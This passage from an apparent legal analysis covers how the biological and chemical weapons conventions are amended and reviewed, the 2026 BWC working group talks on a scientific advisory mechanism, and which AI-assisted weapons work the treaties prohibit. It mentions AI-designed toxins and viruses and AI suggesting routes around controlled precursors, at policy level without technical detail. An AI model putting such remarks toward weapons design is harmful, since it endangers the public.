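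A new protocol is a separate treaty that adds to the old one and binds only the states that join it. It can be the slowest option, since states must negotiate the whole text and then ratify it. A verification system for the biological convention would probably take this form. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which its chair submitted for adoption that December, traces the group's mandate to the 2022 review conference. The report was still unfinished in August 2026, and even a finished report would be only a step towards a protocol.

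### Iran and the missing word "use"

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention does not explicitly ban the use of biological weapons. The Convention relied on the Geneva Protocol of 1925 for that ban, but several states had joined the Protocol with reservations that kept a right to retaliate in kind.

At the Biological Weapons Convention's review conference in November and December 1996, Iran, which Iraq had attacked with chemical weapons in the 1980s, formally proposed adding "use" to the convention's title and to Article I. The other states parties did not adopt the amendment, but they asked the depositaries, the governments that hold the treaty's official copies, to circulate the proposal and collect views. In the same Final Declaration, which they adopted by consensus, they reaffirmed that any use of biological agents or toxins inconsistent with peaceful purposes is "effectively"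 a violation of Article I.

This is a fairly pure case of interpretation. Nobody can use a biological weapon without first acquiring or retaining one, and Article I bans both. In the preamble, the parties also declare that they are determined to exclude completely the possibility of such use. The wording allows this reading and no state blocked it, so there is a good case that the statement is a subsequent agreement under Article 31(3)(a). It needed no ratifications and took effect for all the parties at once.

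Iran's amendment would have made the treaty's text clearer, but its effects would have been worse than those of the 1996 statement. Under Article XI, it would have bound only the states that accepted it. A government that did not accept it could then have argued that the explicit ban on use did not apply to it, and perhaps that use had been lawful until the amendment. The 1996 statement still has a real drawback, because it appears in a conference document and a military lawyer who reads only the treaty will not find it. But this is a smaller problem than having some parties bound by an explicit ban on germ warfare while others claim it is legal.

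### Adding Novichok agents to Schedule 1

Novichok agents are nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. On 4 March 2018 someone used one in the English city of Salisbury, and a woman exposed in nearby Amesbury that June later died. OPCW experts confirmed the chemical's identity and found that it was not on any of the schedules.

A Novichok agent was a chemical weapon under the general purpose criterion even before any such agents were added to Schedule 1, so the gap was in monitoring. A laboratory that made a small quantity of one for permitted research did not have to declare it, whereas a laboratory making sarin, which was already in Schedule 1, did.

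The United States, Canada and the Netherlands jointly proposed a technical change on 16 October 2018. The OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), the resulting decision, dates the Director-General's evaluation to 14 December, one day before the 60-day deadline. The Executive Council recommended adoption on 14 January 2019, 90 days after the proposal.

One state party then objected within the 90 days allowed. The decision does not name it, but TribLive's *Chemical weapons watchdog adds novichok to banned list* reports that Russia first objected to the change and relented after making its own proposal. A vote against an amendment would have blocked the listing, but this objection only moved the question to the Conference in November, about seven months after the change would otherwise have gone through.

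By then there were two proposals. The joint one added two families of chemicals to Schedule 1, and Russia's added more. CBW Events' *Conclusion of the general debate and the Schedule amendment decision(s)* (2019), a daily report from the meeting, describes how the Conference adopted both together by consensus on 27 November. The formal proceedings took a few seconds. Legally, two-thirds of those voting would have been enough. Consensus appears to have required adopting Russia's list as well, which was a small concession because every extra entry widened the monitoring.

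The Director-General notified the parties on 10 December 2019, and the OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) gives 7 June 2020, 180 days later, as the date the change would take effect for all of them. No government had to ratify it. However, the Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2021) records the change as in force for Canada only from 5 February 2021, which is hard to reconcile with Article XV. The OPCW also issued *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) to tell governments what to declare and what inspections to expect.

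The process took almost 20 months from proposal to effect. Without the objection, it could still have taken about a year if the Council and the parties had each used their full 90 days before the 180-day wait. A new family of toxic chemicals, whether discovered by a chemist or an AI system, would face the same timetable before it came under Schedule 1 monitoring, although using it as a weapon would be banned from the first day.

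### The 2021 vote on aerosolised drugs

The third case concerns the law enforcement exemption and chemicals that act on the central nervous system (CNS), such as the anaesthetics that Russian forces pumped into the Moscow theatre in 2002. Switzerland raised the subject of "incapacitants" at the 2008 review conference, and Australia introduced the more precise term "CNS-acting chemicals" in 2014. A draft decision that reached the Executive Council in October 2019 proposed that states treat aerosol release of these chemicals as inconsistent with law enforcement.

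Russia wanted to amend the Convention instead. A Russian paper from 2020, quoted in slides by Dando (2020), a specialist in biological and chemical arms control, called for agreed definitions and then amendments, including to Article II. The Council still recommended the decision in March 2021. In *Statement by H.E. Ambassador A.V. Shulgin*, Russia's ambassador, Shulgin (2021), said that his delegation had voted against the document and that its title, "Understanding", implied it was not a decision.

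The Conference adopted the decision on 1 December 2021 by 85 votes to 10, with 33 abstentions. The OPCW's *Report of the Twenty-Sixth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2021) lists Russia, China and Iran among those against, and India, Pakistan and South Africa among those that abstained. The two-thirds rule counts only votes for and against, as The Trench explains, so the decision passed with 89 per cent. If abstentions had counted, it would have fallen one vote short. The 85 states were fewer than half of the Convention's 193 parties.

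#### What the decision does

In the OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021), the Conference decides that the aerosolised use of these chemicals "is understood to be inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". The decision is based on the existing condition that a chemical's type and quantity must fit its permitted purpose. The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board had found that such chemicals can have a very low safety margin when aerosolised, because the aerosol spreads unevenly, people react differently and the police need a quick effect. A dose that sedates one hostage may therefore kill another.

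The decision does not cover medical or other permitted uses, and it does not define a CNS-acting chemical. It adds nothing to the schedules, so it requires no new declarations or routine inspections. Crowley and Dando point out that it explicitly prohibits only aerosols, not other means of delivery such as dart guns (*Central nervous system weapons dealt a blow*, letter to *Science*, 2022, excerpted in Law in Action's *Treating People Like Roaches*).

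#### Interpretation or amendment in disguise

In their *Joint Statement* (2020), Albania, Australia and other sponsors called the draft "neither a new agreement nor an amendment" and argued that it created no new obligations. They wrote that it was meant to stop states from using the law enforcement exemption to hide offensive work, and that they did not intend to reopen past events.

China, Iran, Russia and Syria, which opposed the decision, argued in their *Joint Statement on behalf of 4 Delegations* (2021) that it "amounts to an amendment", exceeded the Conference's powers and could have no legal effect. The State of Palestine (2021) supported efforts to prohibit the practice but abstained because it believed that states should follow the amendment procedure to reinterpret the Convention.

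Some of the opponents' technical points were good. Iran (2021) argued that the category groups drugs with very different safety margins, and that police already spray tear gas as an aerosol without breaking the Convention. It also read the law enforcement exemption as covering more than riot control agents, which the wording does seem to allow. According to CBW Events, the Convention's ambiguous terms, including "law enforcement", were part of the compromises that made consensus possible. A state that had relied on that ambiguity could feel that a vote had taken away part of the bargain.

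The Russian Federation's *Questions and Answers Regarding the Proposal to Prohibit the Aerosolised Use* (2021) offers the most useful legal test, under which an understanding is valid only if it stems from rules already in the treaty and the parties have reached consensus on it. The decision on aerosolised use arguably passes the first part, because it applies the "types and quantities" condition to what scientists know about aerosols. It fails the second because ten states voted against it. After *Whaling in the Antarctic*, such a text is very hard to present as a subsequent agreement between the parties under Article 31(3)(a).

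It doesn't follow that the decision is void or an amendment. The Convention lets the Conference decide any matter within its scope and requires a two-thirds majority for questions of substance. As the practice of an OPCW organ, the decision can still contribute to interpretation under conclusion 12. A state accused of repeating the Moscow operation would have to defend itself under Article II, where its accusers could cite the decision as evidence of how 85 governments read the exemption. The vote could not make a wrong reading correct, and if the reading is right, the Convention already bound Russia, whatever Russia thinks of the vote. South Korea's delegate came close to this position when he told the Conference that the decision identified a common understanding and created no obligations. Crowley and Dando's worry that the ten opponents "may not feel constrained" is still fair.

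The sponsors had few alternatives. They could not use a technical change, because the law enforcement exemption is in Article II, not in an annex. Any one of the ten opponents could have defeated an amendment. Waiting for consensus would have let Russia, whose operation had prompted much of the concern, block action indefinitely.

The understanding is also provisional, because its text ties it to "the current state of scientific and technological progress". The Conference asked the Scientific Advisory Board to keep the chemistry under review and to report at least once before each review conference. If researchers developed a sedative aerosol that was reliably safe in a crowd, states would have grounds to revisit the 2021 decision without amending the treaty.

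## How review conferences judge new science

Article XII of the Biological Weapons Convention requires states parties, when they review how the treaty is working, to take account of "any new scientific and technological developments relevant to the Convention". Article VIII, paragraph 22 of the Chemical Weapons Convention has nearly the same wording. States usually respond by reaffirming in the conference's final document that the existing ban already applies to whatever scientists have developed since the last conference. This reaffirmation is an additional understanding, which can guide interpretation of the treaty but does not change its text. Neither article requires states to decide whether the treaty needs an amendment, and delegates do not vote on that question.

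### How delegates draft the verdict

Before a review conference of the Biological Weapons Convention, the secretariat and interested governments circulate background papers on recent science. In Geneva, delegates go through the Convention article by article in the Committee of the Whole, a drafting session open to every delegation. The committee sends a draft to the full conference, which adopts the final document by consensus, meaning that no state formally objects.

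The drafters start from the previous conference's declaration. The BWC Seventh Review Conference's *Proposals made to the Committee of the Whole* (2011) reproduced the 2006 declaration article by article, put in bold each paragraph that somebody wanted to change, and then listed the proposed changes. The committee's chair circulated it at the end of the first week of the three-week conference. A paragraph that nobody challenges is likely to survive another five years. According to UN Geneva (2011), the committee built its final draft from working papers, discussions and further proposals made in informal sessions.

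Mistakes can survive in the same way. In 2011 the conference encouraged states to report "at least biannually" on their scientific cooperation, and in 2016 it repeated the phrase. In August 2026 delegates noticed that "biannually" can mean either twice a year or once every two years. They checked the versions in the other five official languages, which all referred to every other year, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), daily reports by the analyst Richard Guthrie.

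Consensus also affects what the conference can say about science. A government can easily agree that the ban covers a new technique, because it has already promised not to make biological weapons by any technique. Agreeing to inspect the laboratories that use the technique, or to pay someone to track it, is much harder. So the declarations are strongest on scope and noticeably weaker on what states should do.

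### The wording on Article I

The sentence about new science appears under Article I, which contains the ban. Its wording has changed several times since the first review conference in 1980.

| Review conference | What the final document did about new science under Article I |
|---|---|
| 1980 | Found the article "sufficiently comprehensive to have covered recent scientific and technological developments" |
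| 1986 | Applied it to developments in fields including microbiology, genetic engineering and biotechnology |
| 1991 | Kept those fields, and made clear that the ban covers agents that people have altered as well as those they have created |
| 1996 | Added molecular biology and "any applications resulting from genome studies" |
| 2001–2002 | Ended without a declaration |
| 2006 | Replaced the list of fields with "all scientific and technological developments" in the life sciences and other relevant sciences |
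| 2011 | Repeated the 2006 wording, and put science on the agenda of the yearly meetings that followed |
| 2016 | Repeated the 2006 wording |
| 2022 | Contained no article-by-article review |

The 1980 conference's wording covered only developments that had already happened, which left room to question whether the treaty applied to later ones. By 1986 genetic engineering was an industry, and that year's conference acknowledged "apprehensions" about it before affirming that Article I applied. It also confirmed that the ban covers synthetic versions of natural toxins.

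Each list of fields was expressly a set of examples, so leaving a field out did not exempt it. The list still grew from three fields in 1986 to five in 1996, and the drafters would have had to keep adding fields such as synthetic biology and genome editing at later conferences. The 2006 formula made these additions unnecessary. The same declaration, which the BWC Seventh Review Conference used as its starting text, also stated that the ban covers agents and toxins "as well as their components", whether they affect people, animals or plants.

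None of these declarations mentions artificial intelligence. The nearest reference is in the work programme that states agreed in 2011, which listed "bioinformatics and computational tools" among the subjects for discussion in 2012. But the 2006 formula includes "other fields of science relevant to the Convention", and it would be perverse to read that as excluding computer science when somebody uses a program to design a pathogen. A future conference could add the words "artificial intelligence", but this would change very little legally, because the Convention already bans developing the pathogen.

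The catch-all sentence from 2006 states the treaty's scope very well, but it is a poor record of whether anyone examined the science. The 1996 declaration shows which research worried governments that year. Delegates could have written the 2006 sentence without reading a scientific paper, and they could repeat it unchanged in 2011 and 2016, even though biologists learned to edit genomes cheaply during that decade.

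The conferences made more specific judgements under other articles. Under Article X, on peaceful cooperation, the 2006 conference recognised that biotechnology increased the potential for both cooperation and misuse, and it urged states with advanced biotechnology to share it. Under Article IV, on national measures, it called on governments to pass laws, including criminal laws, and to secure dangerous agents in laboratories and in transit. It also urged them to teach scientists about the Convention. These passages are specific enough for a government to act on, but "urges" and "calls upon" create no new legal duty.

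### Reviews that end without agreement

The 2022 conference adopted its final document by consensus on 16 December. In a statement reposted in EIN Presswire's *The Ninth Biological Weapons Convention Review Conference*, the United States called the document a step forward but acknowledged that it did not include every improvement Washington had proposed. The document set up the working group on strengthening the Convention but left out the usual article-by-article review, so the 2016 conference was the last to reaffirm that Article I applies to all new science.

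Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention has not changed, and earlier understandings of it do not expire when a review conference fails to repeat them. The fifth review conference is a precedent. Its president suspended the meeting in December 2001 after the United States tried to end the group negotiating a verification protocol. When delegates returned in November 2002, they agreed on a programme of annual meetings but no declaration. No conference reaffirmed the scope of the ban between 1996 and 2006, yet no government could seriously claim that research begun in those years was exempt.

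The chemical convention's review conferences have had a longer run of failures. The first, in 2003, found that the definitions in Article II adequately covered developments in science and technology, and the 2008 and 2013 conferences also ended with agreed documents. In 2018 and 2023, delegates could not reach consensus on a final document. The main disputes were over the use of chemical weapons in Syria and, in 2023, also over Russia. Much of the text on science was not especially controversial, but it could not be adopted without the rest of the document.

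The treaty, the schedules, the inspections and the documents agreed in earlier years all remained in force after the two failed reviews. The OPCW also kept working, because its annual Conference and its Executive Council can take decisions between reviews. A year after the failed 2018 review, the Conference added the Novichok agents to Schedule 1. But the failures left states parties without an updated shared assessment of the science. They last agreed on one at a review conference in 2013, before anybody had shown how easily a drug-discovery program could propose toxic molecules, and their next opportunity is in 2028.

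The biological convention has no comparable organisation to carry on the work. Its review conference decides which meetings will take place over the next five years and what they may discuss, so a failed conference can leave states with almost no programme. The Italian ambassador Leonardo Bencini presided over the 2022 conference. In a farewell speech in August 2026, which the United Nations transcribed, he called it the only conference of its kind to have ended in consensus, even counting those of other treaties, presumably meaning in recent years.

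### Who advises on the science

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires the OPCW's Director-General to set up a Scientific Advisory Board. According to UNIDIR (2026), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, the board's 25 members serve in a personal capacity, not as government representatives. Their terms rotate, and membership is informally balanced by region and gender. The board can set up temporary groups on particular subjects, such as the one that reported on artificial intelligence in 2026. States parties receive the scientists' finished advice, which they can ignore but do not negotiate line by line.

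The biological convention has never had a board like this. Governments bring their own experts to its meetings, so a country with few biologists depends on what the others choose to present. The International Science Council (2025) recommended a dedicated body to assess new science systematically and advise states parties continuously. Scientists had already tested the idea in Trieste in 2024, using artificial intelligence as the subject. AI was a sensible choice because review conferences held every five years would have particular trouble keeping up with it. Between the conferences of 2022 and 2027, language models went from a novelty to tools that many laboratories use every day.

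In 2022 states parties agreed in principle to create a scientific mechanism and left the working group to design it. Under the design, a Review Group open to every state party would discuss the science once a year, and a smaller Reporting Committee of experts would do most of the technical work. Fixed-term working groups could study single subjects. The arrangement is meant to satisfy both governments that want to take part in the discussions and those that want to hear from scientists.

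The draft gives the committee a clumsier structure than the OPCW's board. The committee would monitor developments and report on them to states parties through the Review Group, so its findings would pass through diplomats first. The diplomats might well add useful context, but they could also soften an awkward finding, especially if the Review Group has to decide everything by consensus, which delegates have yet to settle. Speakers at a UNIDIR event in August 2026 noted that when experts disagree among themselves, a report can openly record the dissenting views, and that this is often more useful than forcing everyone to agree.

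### Yearly or every five years

On the afternoon of 18 August 2026, delegates argued about how often the experts should report. The United Nations' *4th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group*, an automatic transcript, shows how the argument began. The draft provided for annual reports. The next phrase, in the square brackets that usually mark disputed text, reserved those reports for consideration by the review conference. The chair, Brazil's ambassador Frederico Meyer, asked whether he could remove the brackets, and nobody objected. South Korea had thought he was deleting the phrase inside them, and then realised he had kept it. France and Panama had made similar mistakes.

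The text agreed a few minutes earlier would have had experts report every year to a conference that meets every five years. Britain said that saving up five annual reports would seriously undermine the value of the advice. Panama thought five years was too long to wait, and Singapore also wanted states to hear from the experts annually. The United States proposed sending each report to the Meeting of States Parties, the annual gathering of the Convention's members.

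Russia pointed out that Article XII gives the job of considering new science to the review conference, and that the article has not changed. Article XII does require the review conference to consider new science, but it does not stop states from doing so sooner. States parties, including Russia, discussed science at their yearly meetings after 2011, and the list of abbreviations in UNIDIR's *Exploring Science and Technology Review Mechanisms Under the BWC* (2023) includes a Meeting of Experts devoted to the subject.

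Iran wanted the Reporting Committee to submit a consolidated report to the Review Group in the year before a review conference, so that the Review Group could decide what advice to pass on. Germany pointed out that if the committee met after the Review Group but before the conference, the Review Group might never see the report. Niger proposed annual reports to one of the yearly bodies, followed by a consolidated report before the review conference.

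The next day, a small group led by Pakistan proposed a compromise close to what Niger had suggested. The Review Group would report annually to states parties, and the review conference would receive a compilation covering five years. The United States and Britain would get their annual reports, Iran would get the Review Group as the channel, and Russia would get a package for the review conference to consider. If the compromise survives, governments would learn of a new AI capability within about a year of the experts noticing it, although any decision could still wait until the next review.

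### Choosing the experts

Delegates found it harder to agree on who the experts should be. The draft called for equitable geographical distribution on the Reporting Committee, and Niger asked for wording that would guarantee this rather than promise an effort to achieve it. Iran, China and several African and Latin American states supported Niger's request. Most speakers also wanted a reference to gender balance, though Iran preferred language about equal opportunities for men and women. The United States wanted to leave out all the disputed wording. According to CBW Events, it was the only delegation that did not join a consensus on the point.

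Choosing committee members by region is a diplomatic habit, but it also has practical value. Uganda's delegate told the final meeting that his country has many disease outbreaks and that he would be shocked if experts discussed them without anyone from the places concerned. A committee drawn mainly from countries with large AI companies might know a lot about models but less about which outbreaks are ordinary. But a regional quota does not guarantee that any member understands machine learning, and the committee will need some who do.

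A separate argument concerned conflicts of interest. The draft asked each expert to submit a statement about any activity that could affect their impartiality. Meyer repeatedly asked what would happen if an expert lied. The draft had no penalty, and he wondered whether the expert or the country that nominated them would be to blame. Russia said it had no such practice at home and worried that opponents could use groundless accusations to block its experts. India, which had seen similar concerns under the chemical convention, suggested making the statements voluntary.

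Canada's delegate, a scientist by training, replied that researchers make these declarations all the time and that nobody sees them as a punishment. France suggested collecting the declarations before appointing anyone, and Britain proposed letting the chair of the relevant body review the membership of an expert who filed an inaccurate declaration. France's suggestion seems the best, because a government could reconsider its nominee early without a public quarrel. Full disclosure would be especially useful on AI, where many of the people who know the most capable models work for the companies that sell them.

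### The working group's last week

By the end of the December 2025 session, the working group had agreed on about half of the chair's 29-page draft, CBW Events reported. In February 2026, delegates provisionally adopted four linked paragraphs after a day spent mostly on the scientific mechanism. The group began its August session with ten working days left, having used 52 in previous years. By the second day, delegates had formally agreed on 90.6 per cent of the text. When the session closed on 21 August, the secretariat put the share agreed formally or informally at 93.5 per cent.

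These figures make the report look closer to completion than it is. Delegates mark formally agreed text in green and informally agreed text in yellow, but no state has to stand by even the green text unless they agree on the whole report. They have also postponed the most difficult subjects, including whether the new bodies must act by consensus and what powers the annual Meeting of States Parties should have.

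On the opening morning, Meyer mentioned recent reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature, and warned that governments might fall behind in understanding such work and preventing its misuse. Delegates then spent most of the day arguing over text they had already agreed on in private. The chair adjourned early and told them to go home and think about whether they wanted to be serious.

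Iran and Russia have raised the most persistent objections in recent sessions. A week before the August meeting, their ministers announced closer cooperation in international bodies, naming the biological convention specifically. Russia repeatedly made its agreement to one paragraph conditional on others, including a disputed paragraph in the annex on the scientific mechanism. It also wants states to consider its proposal for reports on military laboratories overseas. Iran has pressed for the package's cooperation measures and for an expert committee that answers to the Review Group.

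On the final afternoon, Pakistan presented compromise wording on the scientific mechanism. Russia asked to bracket a paragraph because of its link to the consensus rule, and Germany asked to bracket the words "by consensus". Both sides had reason to care about this wording, because a consensus requirement would let any state stop the new bodies from acting. Russia then preferred to return to the chair's older version, and Pakistan withdrew the new paragraph.

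The United States supported faster scientific advice but resisted other parts of the report. It questioned whether verification measures should be legally binding and wanted to delete a reference to the Tianjin biosecurity guidelines, which set out principles for scientists' codes of conduct. It also objected to letting donors that are not states parties, such as the European Union, pay into a fund for international cooperation. Guthrie thought this might signal a change in American policy, and Washington had not made its reasons clear.

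The fund affects the scientific mechanism because the two are part of the same bargain. The 2022 conference proposed one mechanism for reviewing science and another for cooperation under Article X, and the working group has kept their texts parallel. Many developing countries want help with laboratories and disease surveillance, and fewer refusals of export licences, while exporting countries want to keep control over what they sell. A government with no objection to annual reports on AI can therefore still delay them over sanctions or money. Linking the two mechanisms probably helped get both onto the agenda, but it also means that either can fail because of a dispute over the other.

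The working group's final session is due in Geneva from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA. The annual Meeting of States Parties follows from 14 to 16 December and is to choose the dates of the 2027 review conference. Meyer wants the working group's report to let the 2027 conference put the new arrangements into effect immediately. If it only starts another process, states might have to wait until the next conference, in 2032, to use them.

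Bencini was optimistic about December but warned that without an agreement the whole process "risks imploding". In CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), Guthrie doubts that the 2027 conference could achieve much after such a failure, because many states would not want to spend another four years on talks that might go nowhere. He adds that final compromises tend to come when time is short. Some delegates have begun to wonder about using another forum, and he considers the Geneva Protocol of 1925 the obvious candidate. It has no cooperation article, so the argument about balancing two mechanisms would disappear. However, the Protocol deals only with use in war. Scientific advisers working under it could help investigate an alleged attack, but they would have a much weaker claim to examine an AI tool that might help someone prepare one.

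## Which AI capabilities the biological and chemical weapons bans reach

Someone preparing a biological or chemical attack might now use an AI model to develop a germ or poison. The general purpose criterion in both conventions applies to that product, however its maker came up with it. But neither convention mentions tools such as the model, its answers or its weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts, which anyone can copy as a file), so a lawyer has to look for another word in the text that fits what a state did with them.

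The treaties concentrate on physical things because the weapons have needed them. Zarka (2026), in *Revolution or Evolution*, a guide for diplomats, notes that nuclear, biological and chemical weapons have traditionally relied on physical materials, specialised facilities and human expertise. Harvard's Belfer Center sees the new risk in combining frontier models, biological datasets and biotechnology manufacturing. Each is useful on its own, but together they can turn a digital design into something physical.

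The table applies the treaties to seven cases. It covers only what they prohibit, not what anybody monitors.

| Case | What the treaties prohibit | How certain |
|---|---|---|
| An AI-designed pathogen or toxin, once somebody makes it | Making or keeping it without a peaceful justification | Settled |
| An unlisted AI-designed chemical, once somebody makes it | Making or keeping it as a weapon | Settled |
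| A design that exists only as data | Not the file, but possibly the weapons project behind it | File outside, project arguable |
| A specialised model that a state trains for weapons work | The project, but probably not the model | Project arguable, with a strong case |
| A general-purpose AI model that could help a weapon maker | Help that a state knowingly gives | Otherwise outside |
| An AI agent that orders laboratory work | Acquiring the materials for a weapon | Mostly settled on delivery, arguable before |
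| An AI cyberattack | Nothing, unless it releases a pathogen or toxic chemical | Outside, with an arguable exception |

### Agents and chemicals that somebody has made

King, Driscoll and colleagues (August 2026) reported in *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* that AI models trained on DNA had produced complete genomes for bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). The team built and tested nearly 300 of the designs, and 16 worked. Zimmer (2026) explained in the *New York Times* that these viruses do not threaten people, because they all resemble a natural virus that can infect only bacteria.

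Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention applies to all 16 AI-designed bacteriophages because a bacteriophage is a biological agent. They are lawful because they have an obvious peaceful purpose, the treatment of bacterial infections. A state that used the same method to make a human pathogen it could not justify for peaceful purposes would violate Article I, even if the virus was new or a model had written its genome. The 2011 BWC Review Conference's *Final Document* confirms that the article covers agents and toxins "naturally or artificially created or altered".

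Toxins are a slightly harder case. The InterAcademy Partnership's *Exploring possible impact of AI on Biosecurity and International Cooperation* (2024) reports that scientists at the Trieste trial of an advisory body picked out protein design as the AI capability with immediate relevance, because tools that design protein drugs might also design toxic or infectious proteins. A toxin is normally a poison produced by an organism, and a protein designed by software might have no natural counterpart, but the words "artificially created" fit such a protein well. Even if a government insisted on the narrower meaning, the Chemical Weapons Convention would apply, because a poisonous protein is also a toxic chemical.

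An AI-designed virus or bacterium would clearly count as a biological agent under the convention, but there is still some dispute about what else does. In 1996 Cuba accused the United States of attacking its crops by dropping an insect pest from an aircraft. Bijl, Cürük and Ding recall in *The INTENT Framework* that Denmark and the Netherlands then argued that the convention does not cover insects.

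Like the unlisted molecule at the start, a chemical becomes a chemical weapon once somebody makes it as a weapon. Modern Diplomacy also warns that AI could suggest ways to make an agent from ordinary laboratory reagents, avoiding the precursors that governments control. That could evade a control list but not the ban, because any reactant can be a precursor, and even an ordinary reagent becomes a chemical weapon if the buyer intends to make one with it.

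### A design that exists only as data

In the best-known experiment with AI-designed poisons, in 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues used a drug-discovery system to test how easily somebody could misuse it. The system generated more than 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours, some of them new, according to Modern Diplomacy. The team did not synthesise any of the molecules. Firstpost's *Is AI boosting the threat posed by chemical weapons* identifies the organisations involved as Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug-discovery company, and Switzerland's Spiez Laboratory.

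A file of 40,000 chemical structures is not a chemical weapon, because it cannot poison anyone and contains no chemical whose quantity could be checked against a permitted purpose. The same reasoning applies to a viral genome stored as text. States parties to the biological convention have agreed that the ban covers components of agents as well as whole agents, but "component" most naturally means a physical part, such as a piece of DNA, rather than the information needed to make it.

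AI tools produce "digital, not physical outputs", as the InterAcademy Partnership put it, and turning those outputs into a weapon still takes a laboratory, the skill to use it and a good deal of work. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI‑Designed Viruses Are a Test of Whether Biosecurity Can Keep Pace* describes an AI-generated DNA sequence as "several steps away" from a real threat. King and colleagues built only the most promising of thousands of genome designs, and about 95 per cent of those they built did not work.

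That gap may well narrow. The Trieste group thought in February 2024 that protein design tools did not scale to anything as complex as a virus, and King and colleagues published their working viruses two and a half years later. If turning a file into an agent became easy, the legal difference between them would remain but would offer much less protection.

A state may violate the conventions by what it does with a design, even though the design itself is not a weapon. Both conventions prohibit states from *developing* these weapons, and in ordinary language an aircraft company is developing a new plane long before it builds one. Urbina's team ran its experiment to warn people about misuse, which is a legitimate research purpose. If a military laboratory generated the same file to choose a nerve agent for its artillery, the file would be evidence that the state was developing chemical weapons.

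The state might reply that it was only doing research. This would be a reasonable defence if it had thousands of candidate molecules and no plan to make any of them, especially under the biological convention, whose Article I does not mention research. It would be a poor defence once officials had picked a molecule and started looking for someone to produce it.

### Whether a model can be "equipment"

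A government might go further and train a specialised model solely to design agents for its army. Its purpose would be clear. Both conventions ban certain equipment as well as agents and chemicals, which raises the question of whether the model itself is banned equipment.

An AI model that designs biological or chemical agents is probably not banned equipment under either convention. The biological convention bans equipment "designed to use such agents or toxins" for hostile purposes, and a model that designs an agent does not use it. The chemical convention's equipment clause is narrower still, because it concerns the use of munitions and devices, which comes well after the chemical is invented.

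Summaries of the Chemical Weapons Convention can obscure what its definition of a chemical weapon covers. Chaudhry and Klein (2024), in *Chemical Biological Weapons and Artificial Intelligence*, describe the definition as covering equipment "specifically designed to weaponize toxic chemicals". A model trained to invent nerve agents could plausibly meet that description, but the treaty does not use that wording.

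It is also doubtful that software alone counts as equipment. Article X of the biological convention, on peaceful cooperation, lists equipment separately from scientific and technological information, and the 2011 review conference also listed it separately from scientific knowledge and technology. Model weights look more like technological information. States could agree on a broader meaning, but when the BWC Ad Hoc Group was negotiating a verification protocol in the 1990s, it recorded one view that any definition of Article I's terms would in effect amend the convention. Others thought such definitions were indispensable and would not amend it. Even if "equipment" were defined broadly enough to include software, the software would still have to meet the "designed to use" requirement.

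The bans are much more likely to cover software that helps deliver a weapon. Modern Diplomacy raises the concern that AI-guided drones could spread a chemical agent precisely. If a state built a drone to spray nerve agent and trained a model to control the spraying, the drone would be a banned device and the model would be part of it, as a fuse is part of a shell. The ban would not cover an ordinary navigation model installed on the drone, because nobody designed it for that use.

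A model's training data would be useful evidence of its developer's purpose. The developers of Evo 2, one of the models that King and colleagues used, excluded viruses that infect people, animals and plants from its training data. Homeland Security Newswire reports that the model then performed poorly on proteins from human viruses. The exclusion makes it very hard to argue that they designed Evo 2 for weapons use. A state laboratory that chose training data to help make weapons would leave a record of that choice.

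The stronger case against the government with the specialised model is that it is developing a weapon. Article I(1)(c) of the chemical convention also forbids "any military preparations to use chemical weapons", which could apply if the army was basing plans on the model's results. The biological convention has no such clause, so the case there depends only on the word "develop".

It still matters whether the model is equipment, because the treaties' rules on what governments may not keep and what they must destroy apply to agents, chemicals, weapons and equipment. A government caught with a pathogen it cannot justify having must get rid of it. If its model is in none of those four categories, the government could destroy the pathogen, promise to stop the project and argue that it may keep the model's weights.

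### What counts as assistance

A general-purpose AI model clearly does not meet the design test, because it has no single intended use. If the conventions apply to it at all, they do so through the assistance clauses, which concern a state's help to others.

The two clauses differ in whom they cover. Article III of the Biological Weapons Convention, which Pearson (1998) quotes in full in *Article III*, forbids a state to transfer the banned items "to any recipient whatsoever", or to assist, encourage or induce "any State, group of States or international organizations" to make or acquire them. Article I(1)(d) of the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids a state to help anyone, in any way, to do what the convention prohibits.

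If a state gave a terrorist group an AI model that helped it make a pathogen, Article III of the biological convention, read literally, would not cover the act. Its ban on transfers applies to any recipient, but the model is not a banned item. Its ban on assistance could cover providing the model, but does not mention terrorist groups among those whom states must not assist. The chemical convention would clearly cover the equivalent act. The biological convention's 2011 review conference narrowed the gap by reaffirming, by consensus, that Article III is "sufficiently comprehensive to cover any recipient whatsoever", including recipients below the level of a state. Security Council resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, also forbids states to support non-state groups that seek such weapons.

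#### What the state has to know

Neither clause specifies what a state must know or intend. "In any way" can't cover every contribution, because both conventions encourage peaceful scientific exchange, and the 2011 conference told states not to use Article III to restrict it. Otherwise, a country could violate the treaty by exporting a chemistry textbook that a weapons scientist later bought. But requiring the state to want the weapon would be too narrow, since it would excuse a government that knowingly supplied a germ-warfare laboratory because it needed the money.

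The most sensible reading of the assistance clauses is that a state breaches them only if it knows what it is helping with. "Encourage" and "induce" describe deliberate acts, which suggests that "assist", in the same list, does not cover help given in ignorance. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility support this reading. Under them, a state that aids another state's wrongful act is responsible if it knows the circumstances of that act, though the Commission's commentary adds that it must give the aid in order to facilitate the act. The articles set out a general rule about complicity, so they guide the reading of the assistance clauses but do not settle it.

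#### Applying it to a general-purpose model

The Belfer Center regards lower barriers as the most immediate risk, because language models can help inexperienced people search the literature and solve practical problems that once took decades of experience. But a state does not violate the assistance clauses when a foreign weapons scientist gets such help from a popular chatbot run by a company based there, as long as the state didn't provide the chatbot, direct the company, or know about the scientist.

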